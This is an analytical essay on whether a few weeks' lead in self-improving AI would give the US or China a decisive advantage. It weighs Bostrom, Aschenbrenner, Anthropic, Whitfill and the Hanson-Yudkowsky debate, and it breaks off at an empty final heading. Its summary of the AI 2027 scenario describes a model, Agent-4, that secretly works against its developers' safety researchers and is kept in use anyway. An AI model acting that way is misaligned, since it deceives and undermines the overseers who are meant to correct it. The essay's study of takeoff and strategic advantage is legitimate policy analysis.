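# Would a Few Weeks' Lag Be Decisive in a US-China Race to Self-Improving AI?

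## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their existing models to do much of the research and engineering for their next ones. Some researchers, executives and officials expect this feedback to become so fast one day that a developer who is a few weeks ahead when the speedup begins will never be caught. In Washington, the argument is mostly about China. On this view, whichever of the two countries has the first developer to reach that point will keep a permanent advantage over the other.

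Some versions of this view are stronger than others. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *RSI递归自进化* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a commercial version, in which the first company to get self-improvement working gains a permanent and growing lead. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes a stronger version from Silicon Valley, in which an AI past some threshold might need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. The idea has also shaped policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how US policy circles came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first.

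### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, but usage varies a good deal. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed RSI in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Companies today use the term more loosely, for models that write code, run experiments and help to train a successor. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no people.

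In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, using recursive self-improvement (RSI) in two senses: a "maximalist" one, where an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, where the labs' productivity keeps compounding. It makes most sense to treat RSI as a matter of degree and reserve "full RSI" for the case with no human involvement. Thirty-five Chinese researchers similarly set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

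On that scale, the leading companies say that RSI has begun in part, and none reports full RSI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, but the company wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Also in September, Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

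In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry and has driven much faster progress since the summer. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full RSI, which implies that full RSI had not yet happened. Chinese developers want RSI too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

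An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, use a more recent test, which is whether advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion but are probably getting close.

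So RSI can happen without an intelligence explosion. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of RSI has been under way for years, with researchers using one generation of models to write code for the next. The race argument depends on much more than this kind of RSI.

Whether a lead of a few weeks is decisive also depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. AI could speed up chipmaking as well as software development, but hardware improvements require years of manufacturing and construction, while a better model can be used for research almost immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* named the faster kind a software intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms and training alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. This is the kind that matters for such a short lead, because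 a chip factory takes far longer than a few weeks to build.

Takeoff is the period between AI that matches the top human researchers and AI far beyond them, and the speed of takeoff is how long that period lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasized its length because a short takeoff gives rivals less time to get through it too. Older texts sometimes use the word differently. Cunningham quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who in 2018 defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures can differ, because software could improve rapidly inside one company for months before any economic statistic changed.

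### What would count as decisive

Bostrom also supplied the term for what the winner would gain, a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use the phrase. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that Amodei has spoken of "robust military superiority" and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats all three phrases as the same idea.

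That is a little generous, since a state can be militarily superior to another and still fail to rule it. Aschenbrenner makes the stronger claim elsewhere, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, where he predicts that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opponent. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, including safety from any attack that others can mount now or later. That requirement is hard to meet against a rival with nuclear weapons.

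"Decisive" therefore has a weaker and a stronger meaning, and people often confuse the two. In the weaker sense, rivals never catch up, while in the stronger sense, the leader can impose its will on them. A company could stay ahead of its competitors forever without dominating them, much as one firm can make the best jet engines for decades. Most commercial claims about RSI support, at best, a lead that is decisive in the weaker sense, but the national security argument depends on the stronger one.

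### Lag, capability gap and compute

"How far ahead is the leader?" has at least three answers, in different units.

Lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. If a US model first does a task in March and a Chinese model first does it in September, the lag is six months.

The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment. It can be measured in months or years of progress at the pace that held before AI sped up research. The speed multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs than it did before, and it determines how large a gap a given lag produces. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks at ten times today's pace. A follower five weeks behind would then be missing about a year of progress at today's pace, even though it had not slowed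 down.

The lag in calendar time and the gap in capability can move in opposite directions. Suppose a follower halves its lag from six months to three while research comes to run four times as fast. Its capability gap has doubled, from half a year of research at the original pace to a full year. Claims that China is catching up and that it is falling further behind could therefore both be true at the same time.

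Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, measure the gap at one moment in points, not weeks. In the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) cites an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Converting that 18-point gap into weeks requires knowing when a US model first scored 47. The gap also depends on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October, adding harder reasoning and real software engineering, and the same Kimi model fell from fourth in the world to twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests exposed a difference that the old ones hid, which may well be so, but the revision did not change how far apart the labs were in time.

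Compute, the computing capacity used to train and operate AI models and to run experiments, is distinct from lag. In a paper on two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A compute advantage tends to produce a lag, and writers easily shift from discussing one to discussing the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting less compute, and therefore weaker models, while keeping the lag to one or two years rather than four or five.

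But a country can eliminate its lag and still have less compute. If a follower stole the leader's best model, its lag and the capability gap would both fall to zero. With a tenth of the chips, though, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of that model to do research, and it might be falling behind again by the next day. Conversely, a country with plenty of chips and a poor model has an advantage it cannot yet use.

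### Which race

Talk of "the AI race" covers several contests, and a few weeks means something different in each.

The leading US companies are racing one another, and they are close. On the index that Qi cites, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, three points behind Claude. A decisive lead would give one company an advantage over its American competitors as much as over China, and perhaps over the US government. This is why Chan and colleagues worry about checks on power within states as well as between them. The lead would be American in any useful sense only if the government could direct what the company did with it.

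The gap between US and Chinese developers is larger, and Qi says it had at one point shrunk to a few months. It now matters for safety policy as well as rivalry. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the US lead over China "is nowhere near that long".

The lag also depends on whether one compares the models companies use privately or the ones they sell. Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Parker Whitfill, one of the METR researchers, expects them to continue keeping their best models for themselves. Outsiders mostly compute lags from public releases. If a US company holds a model back for two months and a Chinese company releases its equivalent at once, the lag computed this way is two months too short. Companies use their private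 models to do AI research, so the lead in private models is the one that compounds.

### Four conditions

Mateusz separates four theses that advocates of racing often conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the US to have one, that the US can get one soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing remains its best bet even after rivals react. Whether a few weeks' lag would be decisive is mostly a question about what is achievable, so someone could answer yes and still think the race is a terrible idea.

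The answer is yes only if four conditions are all true. Later sections set out the main positions and then test each condition in turn.

1. AI research speeds up enough. Without a speed-up, a few weeks' lag is a few weeks' worth of progress, which is not much of an advantage over anybody. Much depends on the returns to software research, written *r*: the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Above 1, self-improvement accelerates; below 1, it fades. Scarce compute or data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs could hold it back even when *r* is high. Sceptics whom Huxiu cites expect an S-shaped curve, with a plateau that only new principles can break.

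2. The leader keeps or widens its lead. The follower is automating its research too, so its own pace rises, only later. The leader may meanwhile hit a plateau, suffer an accident, or choose pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead."

3. The follower cannot copy or steal its way back. It might take the model itself, or train its own model on the outputs of the stronger one, a technique known as distillation. It might start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Whitfill adds a simpler route: if the leader sells access to its latest model, a follower can use that model to build the next one without having paid for any of the earlier steps.

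4. The capability gap becomes power before rivals respond. Wang doubts the whole idea unless the advantage "is decisive immediately", and recalls that the US could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also note that scientific experiments and new supply chains take time however clever the AI is, and that a rival who sees the moment coming has a reason to strike first.

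A claim that depends on four conditions is less likely to be true than any one of them. For illustration, if each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were unrelated, all four would hold about 24% of the time. In fact they are related, because a very fast takeoff opens a wider gap in the same few weeks and leaves rivals less time to copy or respond. This is why so much of the debate is about speed. But faster research also makes theft more valuable to the follower, because a stolen model immediately brings it level with the leader's latest work, which then represents more months of progress.

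## The case that a short lead could be decisive

The original form of the argument, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, compares the length of takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. If takeoff is shorter, the first project finishes takeoff before the second starts it, and for a while its owner has a superintelligence while everyone else has, at best, an AI of about human level.

### Takeoff against lag

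To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century. The second country to build an atomic bomb was about 49 months behind the first, and the lag was 36 months for the hydrogen bomb and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Other rocket technologies had much shorter lags of four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles and one month for putting a person in space. Spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible helped many of the followers.

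He then distinguished three cases. A fast takeoff takes hours, days or weeks. That is shorter than these lags, so two projects would almost certainly not go through it at the same time. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, and several projects would go through it together, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A moderate takeoff falls in between, and either one project or several could be going through it at a time.

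On this comparison alone, a lead of a few weeks is decisive only if the whole takeoff is over within those weeks. But Bostrom also argued that the outcome depends on how far apart the projects are when they come out of takeoff. If takeoff starts slowly and then accelerates, that distance grows, so shorter leads matter more. He compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, with the gap between them widening once the leader reaches the top and starts downhill.

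Bostrom defined the crossover as the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world put together. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its follower reached the crossover. Bostrom thought that would be decisive, even though the two takeoffs would overlap for six months.

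He also put the idea into an equation. The AI's capability, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by its resistance to improvement, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

In one of his illustrations, people supply a constant effort, enough to double the AI's capability every 18 months. The AI adds effort in proportion to its own capability, and its resistance to improvement falls in inverse proportion to that capability (*R* = 1/*I*). The first doubling after the crossover then takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold improvement takes just under 18 months.

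A second project on the same curve, one month behind, would trail the leader's capability by less than 10% when the leader reaches the crossover. When the leader reaches 1,000 times the crossover level, the second project would have reached only about 25 times the crossover level.

This result depends heavily on resistance falling. Bostrom also considered the case where resistance stays constant and growth is exponential. A project one month behind then trails by the same ratio throughout. He offered both cases only as illustrations. With falling resistance, his curve reaches infinity after 18 months, which no real system will do.

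KatjaGrace (2014) commented in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion guide to this chapter of the book, that most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If so, a follower could look close behind until quite late, and a small gap today would be weak evidence of a small gap at the end.

The leader also has to stop the follower from copying. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually helps whoever is behind, but he expected it to help less as the gap grows, because a project too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. An AI system also has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. And Bostrom thought a leader with superintelligence might make a temporary lead permanent by sabotaging its competitors.

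One case on Bostrom's own list fits his argument poorly, though. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and it did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Bostrom answers that doing so would have brought horrible losses, and that a larger technological advantage could make such losses small. He may well be right, but then the size of the advantage matters as well as its existence, and comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag does not show how large the advantage would be.

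### From automated research to military power

Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the argument gives more numbers and describes how better AI would lead to military victory. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he begins by observing that an AI only needs to be able to do AI research to start an intelligence explosion, and people already do that research entirely on computers. He expected AI to match the best human researchers by about the end of 2027.

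A company that built an AI able to do a human researcher's work could then run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated that the leading companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that each might soon work at 100 times human speed. A leading lab at the time had a few hundred people doing this work.

He claimed that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Better algorithms had been making AI about three times more efficient each year, so ten years of such progress would make it about 100,000 times more efficient. He thought automated researchers could achieve that in a year or less. In his view, this would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. This time, the jump would start from an AI already as good as the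 best researchers.

The tenfold figure allows for several bottlenecks. Aschenbrenner considered compute for experiments the most important, but he thought automated researchers would use it far better than people do. Colleagues at AI labs had told him that most projects could cut their compute use by a factor of three to ten just by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.

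The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, which Bradbury attributed to a lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had been working on the wrong problems, without the detailed knowledge that the labs keep to themselves. That might explain why academics contribute so little, but it doesn't show that automated researchers would get ten times as much out of the same chips. For that, he relied mostly on judgement.

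He also considered whether progress would fizzle out as ideas became harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. If those figures are right, *r* is about 2, well above the level at which self-improvement accelerates. But the estimate attributes all of the efficiency gains to researchers, even though their compute was also growing rapidly.

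Allowing for tasks that are hard to automate, Aschenbrenner sketched a more gradual schedule. AI research would run at 1.5 to 2 times its normal speed in 2026 or 2027, more than three times in 2027 or 2028, and ten times or more in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 fits this schedule fairly well. Aschenbrenner called an overnight explosion implausible. He mainly expected the step from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, or a few months or a few years at the extremes.

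The last step in the argument is military. A country with a superintelligence could put it to work on robotics, weapons and every other branch of technology, and Aschenbrenner thought it could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrated the effect of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition at best roughly matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

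In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as that. The arithmetic works at least towards the upper end of his range. If military technology advances ten times faster than normal, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress at the normal rate.

The Gulf War comparison doesn't show that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. If military research ran about ten times faster than normal, a four-week lead would amount to about nine months of progress, and no army has lost a war in 100 hours because it was nine months behind. For a four-week lead to equal even 20 years of progress, research would have to run about 260 times faster than normal. The coalition had also built and deployed its better weapons before the war began, while a country with a few weeks' lead might have only the designs.

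Aschenbrenner does say that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, but through a different mechanism. A few months could separate AI of roughly human level from AI well beyond it. The first superintelligences might then be enough without decades' worth of new weapons, if they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking or run small drone swarms that threatened its leaders. He is more tentative here, calling this "plausible" and introducing the examples with "perhaps".

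He also applies the argument to countries that, unlike Iraq, have nuclear weapons. He expects better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles before launch, and cheap interceptors to stop any that remain. Building this hardware would take much longer than improving software, so this part of the argument fits a lead of years far better than a lead of weeks.

### A lead too short to spend

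A short lead also affects how careful the leader can be. Bostrom (2017) imagined a developer that has a working AI but needs another six months to make sure it can control the system. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this work may be overtaken by a less careful one. Bostrom warned that publishing AI research openly would make the race closer, because everyone would have the same algorithms. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States could give up some of a two-year lead for safety but would have no margin with a two-month lead.

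The best-known description of that choice is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast, not as advice. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could produce a winner, though he later acknowledged a big mistake in the argument.

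By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, partly because it has a stolen model. OpenBrain's AI is speeding up research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. American defence officials worry that a *six-month* lead might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack.

In September, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They want to stop using it and go back to an older model until they understand what is wrong. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is still just two months behind.

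A committee of company and government representatives makes the decision, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent has fallen three months behind and China is offering major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" A summary by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, describes China at the branch point as "only a few months behind", but the scenario consistently puts the gap at two months.

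In *AI 2027*, fictional officials think a six-month lead might be decisive. The scenario treats a two-month lead as too small to risk losing, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that a lead of that length would win the race.

The scenario shows why two months could seem like a long time to the committee deciding whether to pause. At 25 to 50 times the normal pace, OpenBrain makes four to eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in two months. If the committee believed those numbers, it would see even a short pause as giving away years of work. At that pace, the AI showing warning signs would also be changing faster than anyone could study it.

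### Compute that compounds

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* base their case mainly on automated researchers. In Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, the lead begins with chips. A lab with more compute can run more experiments, so it discovers more ways to make its models efficient and gets more out of its compute. Anthropic expects this loop to tighten as models do more of the research, so that an advantage in compute becomes an advantage in algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself."

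Bostrom and Anthropic give different reasons why a lead would last. In Bostrom's account, the leader wins because it started earlier, even if the follower has equal resources. In Anthropic's, the leader keeps pulling away because it has more chips, which the follower can't easily get. A few weeks' lead would then mostly result from the chip advantage, which could also produce a much larger lead. But a lab with a few weeks' lead and no more compute than its rival would have little reason to expect that lead to grow.

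In the first of two scenarios Anthropic describes for 2028, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 to match the best American model of 2028. Anthropic says this lead would give democracies time to set the rules for AI and give China more reason to cooperate on safety.

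In the second version, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheaper systems abroad. Anthropic calls this "neck-and-neck" and wants to prevent it, though Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

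The company also writes that calling the competition a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest in four areas: the quality of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers model quality the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by doing better at adoption and distribution. So the durable lead it has in mind is decisive only in the weaker sense, if at all.

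Its strongest evidence that being first matters at all comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. That advantage could matter within weeks. But the Firefox example also shows that defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities, which leaves a smaller advantage for whoever gets the same capability next.

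Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks the government to enforce chip controls more strictly, to punish Chinese companies that copy American models, and to promote American AI abroad. The first two measures would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the third would help it find customers. Its argument could still be right, and Amodei's later proposals to slow down frontier research would restrict his own company too. But because these policies depend on the argument's most important claim, that an advantage in compute compounds, that claim needs support beyond Anthropic's word.

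### Weeks, months or years

None of these authors says that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. Aschenbrenner talks about a lead of years, or months if things move quickly, and Anthropic is aiming for one to two years. Bostrom gives no fixed length, but his worked example uses six months. Dan Wang described a Silicon Valley belief that involves weeks or hours, but those refer to how long takeoff would last, not to the size of the lead.

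Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario comes closest to supporting this case. If takeoff took only days, a lead of a few weeks would be more than enough to be decisive. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not say that fast was the most likely of the three, and he was writing in 2014 about a hypothetical AI. Aschenbrenner, writing ten years later with large language models in mind, expected takeoff to last about a year.

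*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, treats a very short lag as a sign of close competition. It places two American companies one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027 and describes both as strong competitors.

So the claim about weeks is an extrapolation from arguments about months and years, though it isn't absurd. At Agent-4's speed, three weeks would bring three years' worth of algorithmic progress, and on Bostrom's steepest curve even a month leaves the follower far behind. But the lead has to come after research has already sped up enormously, and the leader has to use it before the rival catches up. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". If that is right, a country with a lead of a few weeks might finish deploying its new capability at about the time its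 rival acquired the same one.

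## The case that a short lead would not be decisive

A short lead helps only if the leader can keep its gains to itself long enough to use them. Companies that sell AI may find that hard, because the AI they sell is increasingly able to do the research that put them ahead.

### Starting from the leader's latest model

In Whitfill's version of this objection, a leading company trains a model, which trains a better one, which trains a third. The company then sells access to the third model, and a fast follower (a company that lets others go first and then moves quickly) uses it to train a fourth. The follower is now ahead, and it has spent far less on research because it didn't develop the second and third models itself.

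A rented AI researcher helps a competitor more than most products do. The competitor can put it to work the same day, whereas a company that buys a rival's jet engine still has to work out how to make one.

The example is a little too generous to the follower. The leader had the third model first and can start on a fourth before anyone else, so the follower gets ahead only if it takes the last step faster, perhaps by spending the money it saved on more chips. But the example does show that once the leader sells a model, its lead consists only of the work it has done since finishing that model.

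But the leader doesn't have to sell its best model. It could use that model internally and sell weaker ones, models that excel at a few narrow jobs, or just the products its AI creates. It could also cap outsiders' use of the model. If AI research requires thousands of copies working at once, a cap could stop a rival from running a laboratory on rented AI while barely affecting most customers. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it.

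Holding models back costs money. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that a project that isolates itself stops others from building on its gains, but also gives up revenue it needs to grow. Chips that are running an internal model also can't serve paying customers. Competition limits how much a company can hold back. OpenAI and Google are only three points behind Anthropic on the index that Qi cites, so Anthropic couldn't withhold much before customers had a reason to leave. A government that wanted to protect a national lead could make up the lost revenue, but it would have to do so for every leading company, because any it left out would keep selling.

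The strength of Whitfill's argument depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts two years, a company can hardly stop selling its best models for that long. If it lasts six weeks, the company gives up only six weeks of sales, a small loss compared with several generations of progress. So the argument is strong against a lead that has to last for years, but much weaker in a very fast takeoff, where a lead of weeks would matter most. In that case the follower would probably have to steal the model.

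### Why catching up may be easier than staying ahead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a slight lead would be worth much. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels, starting from level 1 today. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, even a rival one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a one-level lead may never be decisive, and that a leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15.

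Nobody has defined these levels, and the numbers are only an example, but they give a sense of how fast the leader would have to improve. To be 15 levels ahead of a rival three weeks behind, it would have to climb a level about every 34 hours.

They also argue from the cost of each improvement, citing Brundage and Werner on the diminishing returns from adding compute and data. If each improvement costs more than the last, the leader always pays more for its next one than its followers pay for theirs. For example, if each level cost twice as much as the one before, a follower that could afford half as much as the leader would be just one level behind. To be 15 levels ahead, the leader would need to spend about 33,000 times as much on its latest level as the follower spent on its own. The follower may also save money through distillation.

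Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make an exception for better algorithms. An AI might find ways to train its successor more efficiently, and the successor might find still better ones, without needing more chips or data. If the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next, progress could be fast and the leader could get far ahead. In the illustration above, an AI that halved the cost of training each time it moved up a level would fully offset the rising cost.

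That is a very large exception, because it describes a software intelligence explosion, which is what people expect when they argue that a lead would be decisive. Diminishing returns to compute and data are a good reason to doubt that a lead would grow under ordinary progress. But when AI systems improve the algorithms themselves, the outcome depends on *r*, the returns to software research, and on whether followers learn the new algorithms too.

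Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and that people might lose control of the AI in an intelligence explosion, in which case no country would have the advantage. They don't claim that any of these objections is conclusive. To reflect them in a simple table of payoffs, they lower the value of being the only country to race by just one point, from 4 to 3, which is what each country gets if neither races.

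### One project against the rest of the world

The oldest dispute about leads is whether AI progress would be *local*, meaning mainly inside one project. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, huge increase in one AI's abilities. According to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected this increase to take weeks or hours and to produce an AI far smarter than anything else.

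Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan could work.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build better ones still. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a large head start on a very important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it dramatically better at making tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community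 of builders and users.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this would leave so little room for a breakaway. Suppose a field makes 1,000 equally useful small improvements a year, and the best laboratory finds 100 of them. If everyone else learns each one after three months, the laboratory has about 25 improvements that nobody else has, equal to about nine days of the field's progress. Even if it kept its own discoveries secret forever while learning everyone else's, it would gain only about five weeks on the others each year. To break away, it would have to find more improvements than the rest of the field combined.

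If progress depends on one great insight, the numbers are completely different, because whoever has the insight has nearly everything. Hanson called this kind of technology "lumpy" and listed lumpiness among more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead also grows when winning once makes it easier to win again, and it shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards. Hanson thought farming and industry produced less lopsided wins than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

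Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list but added recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart improved his team's tools, but the people using them still had the same brains.

Yudkowsky also objected to treating AIs as just more researchers. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because much of the work has to happen in order. An AI that thinks much faster could do those steps much sooner. Even a week, he wrote, is long enough for a two-gigahertz processor to carry out about 10<sup>15</sup> operations one after another.

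That is a good reason to expect fast progress, but Hanson expected fast progress too. He guessed that an economy of copied human minds would double its output every week to month, but he didn't expect one project to produce most of that growth. In a later criticism of Bostrom's book, he asked what would give a single project such an advantage when the rest of the world was already trying as hard as it could to innovate, and when better software would also help everyone else make better software. He compared the idea to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" on his own and carries it into the town square.

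Yudkowsky's main answer was that AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. Two AIs with different designs would form their own concepts of an apple and in effect think in different languages, so it would be easier for each to relearn everything from scratch. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few standards. Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth on this point, since distillation works even between the models of rival companies.

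Hanson's prediction that AI would begin with uploaded human brains has done less well. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that this now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought Hanson was right that AI would need a great deal of human knowledge, since the leading models of the time relied heavily on imitating experts.

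His argument is harder to apply to the United States and China. He asked whether a small project could outpace the rest of the world, and the leading AI companies are no longer small. Some of the factors he listed also favour a larger gap between the two countries. Export controls on chips make resources less equal, and he listed legal barriers to sharing as a reason for leads to grow. Information also leaks more easily between two companies in San Francisco than from either of them to a company in Beijing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that talent was still moving between countries and that many of the best models were open-weight.

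The argument also breaks down at a clear point, which Bostrom called the crossover. If the leader's AI finds 10,000 improvements a year while the rest of the world finds 900, secrecy becomes very valuable. Hanson asked how one project could reach that point without its competitors reaching it at about the same time. Competitors only a few weeks behind may well do that, but by then those weeks could also matter much more than they did before.

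### A slightly worse AI comes first

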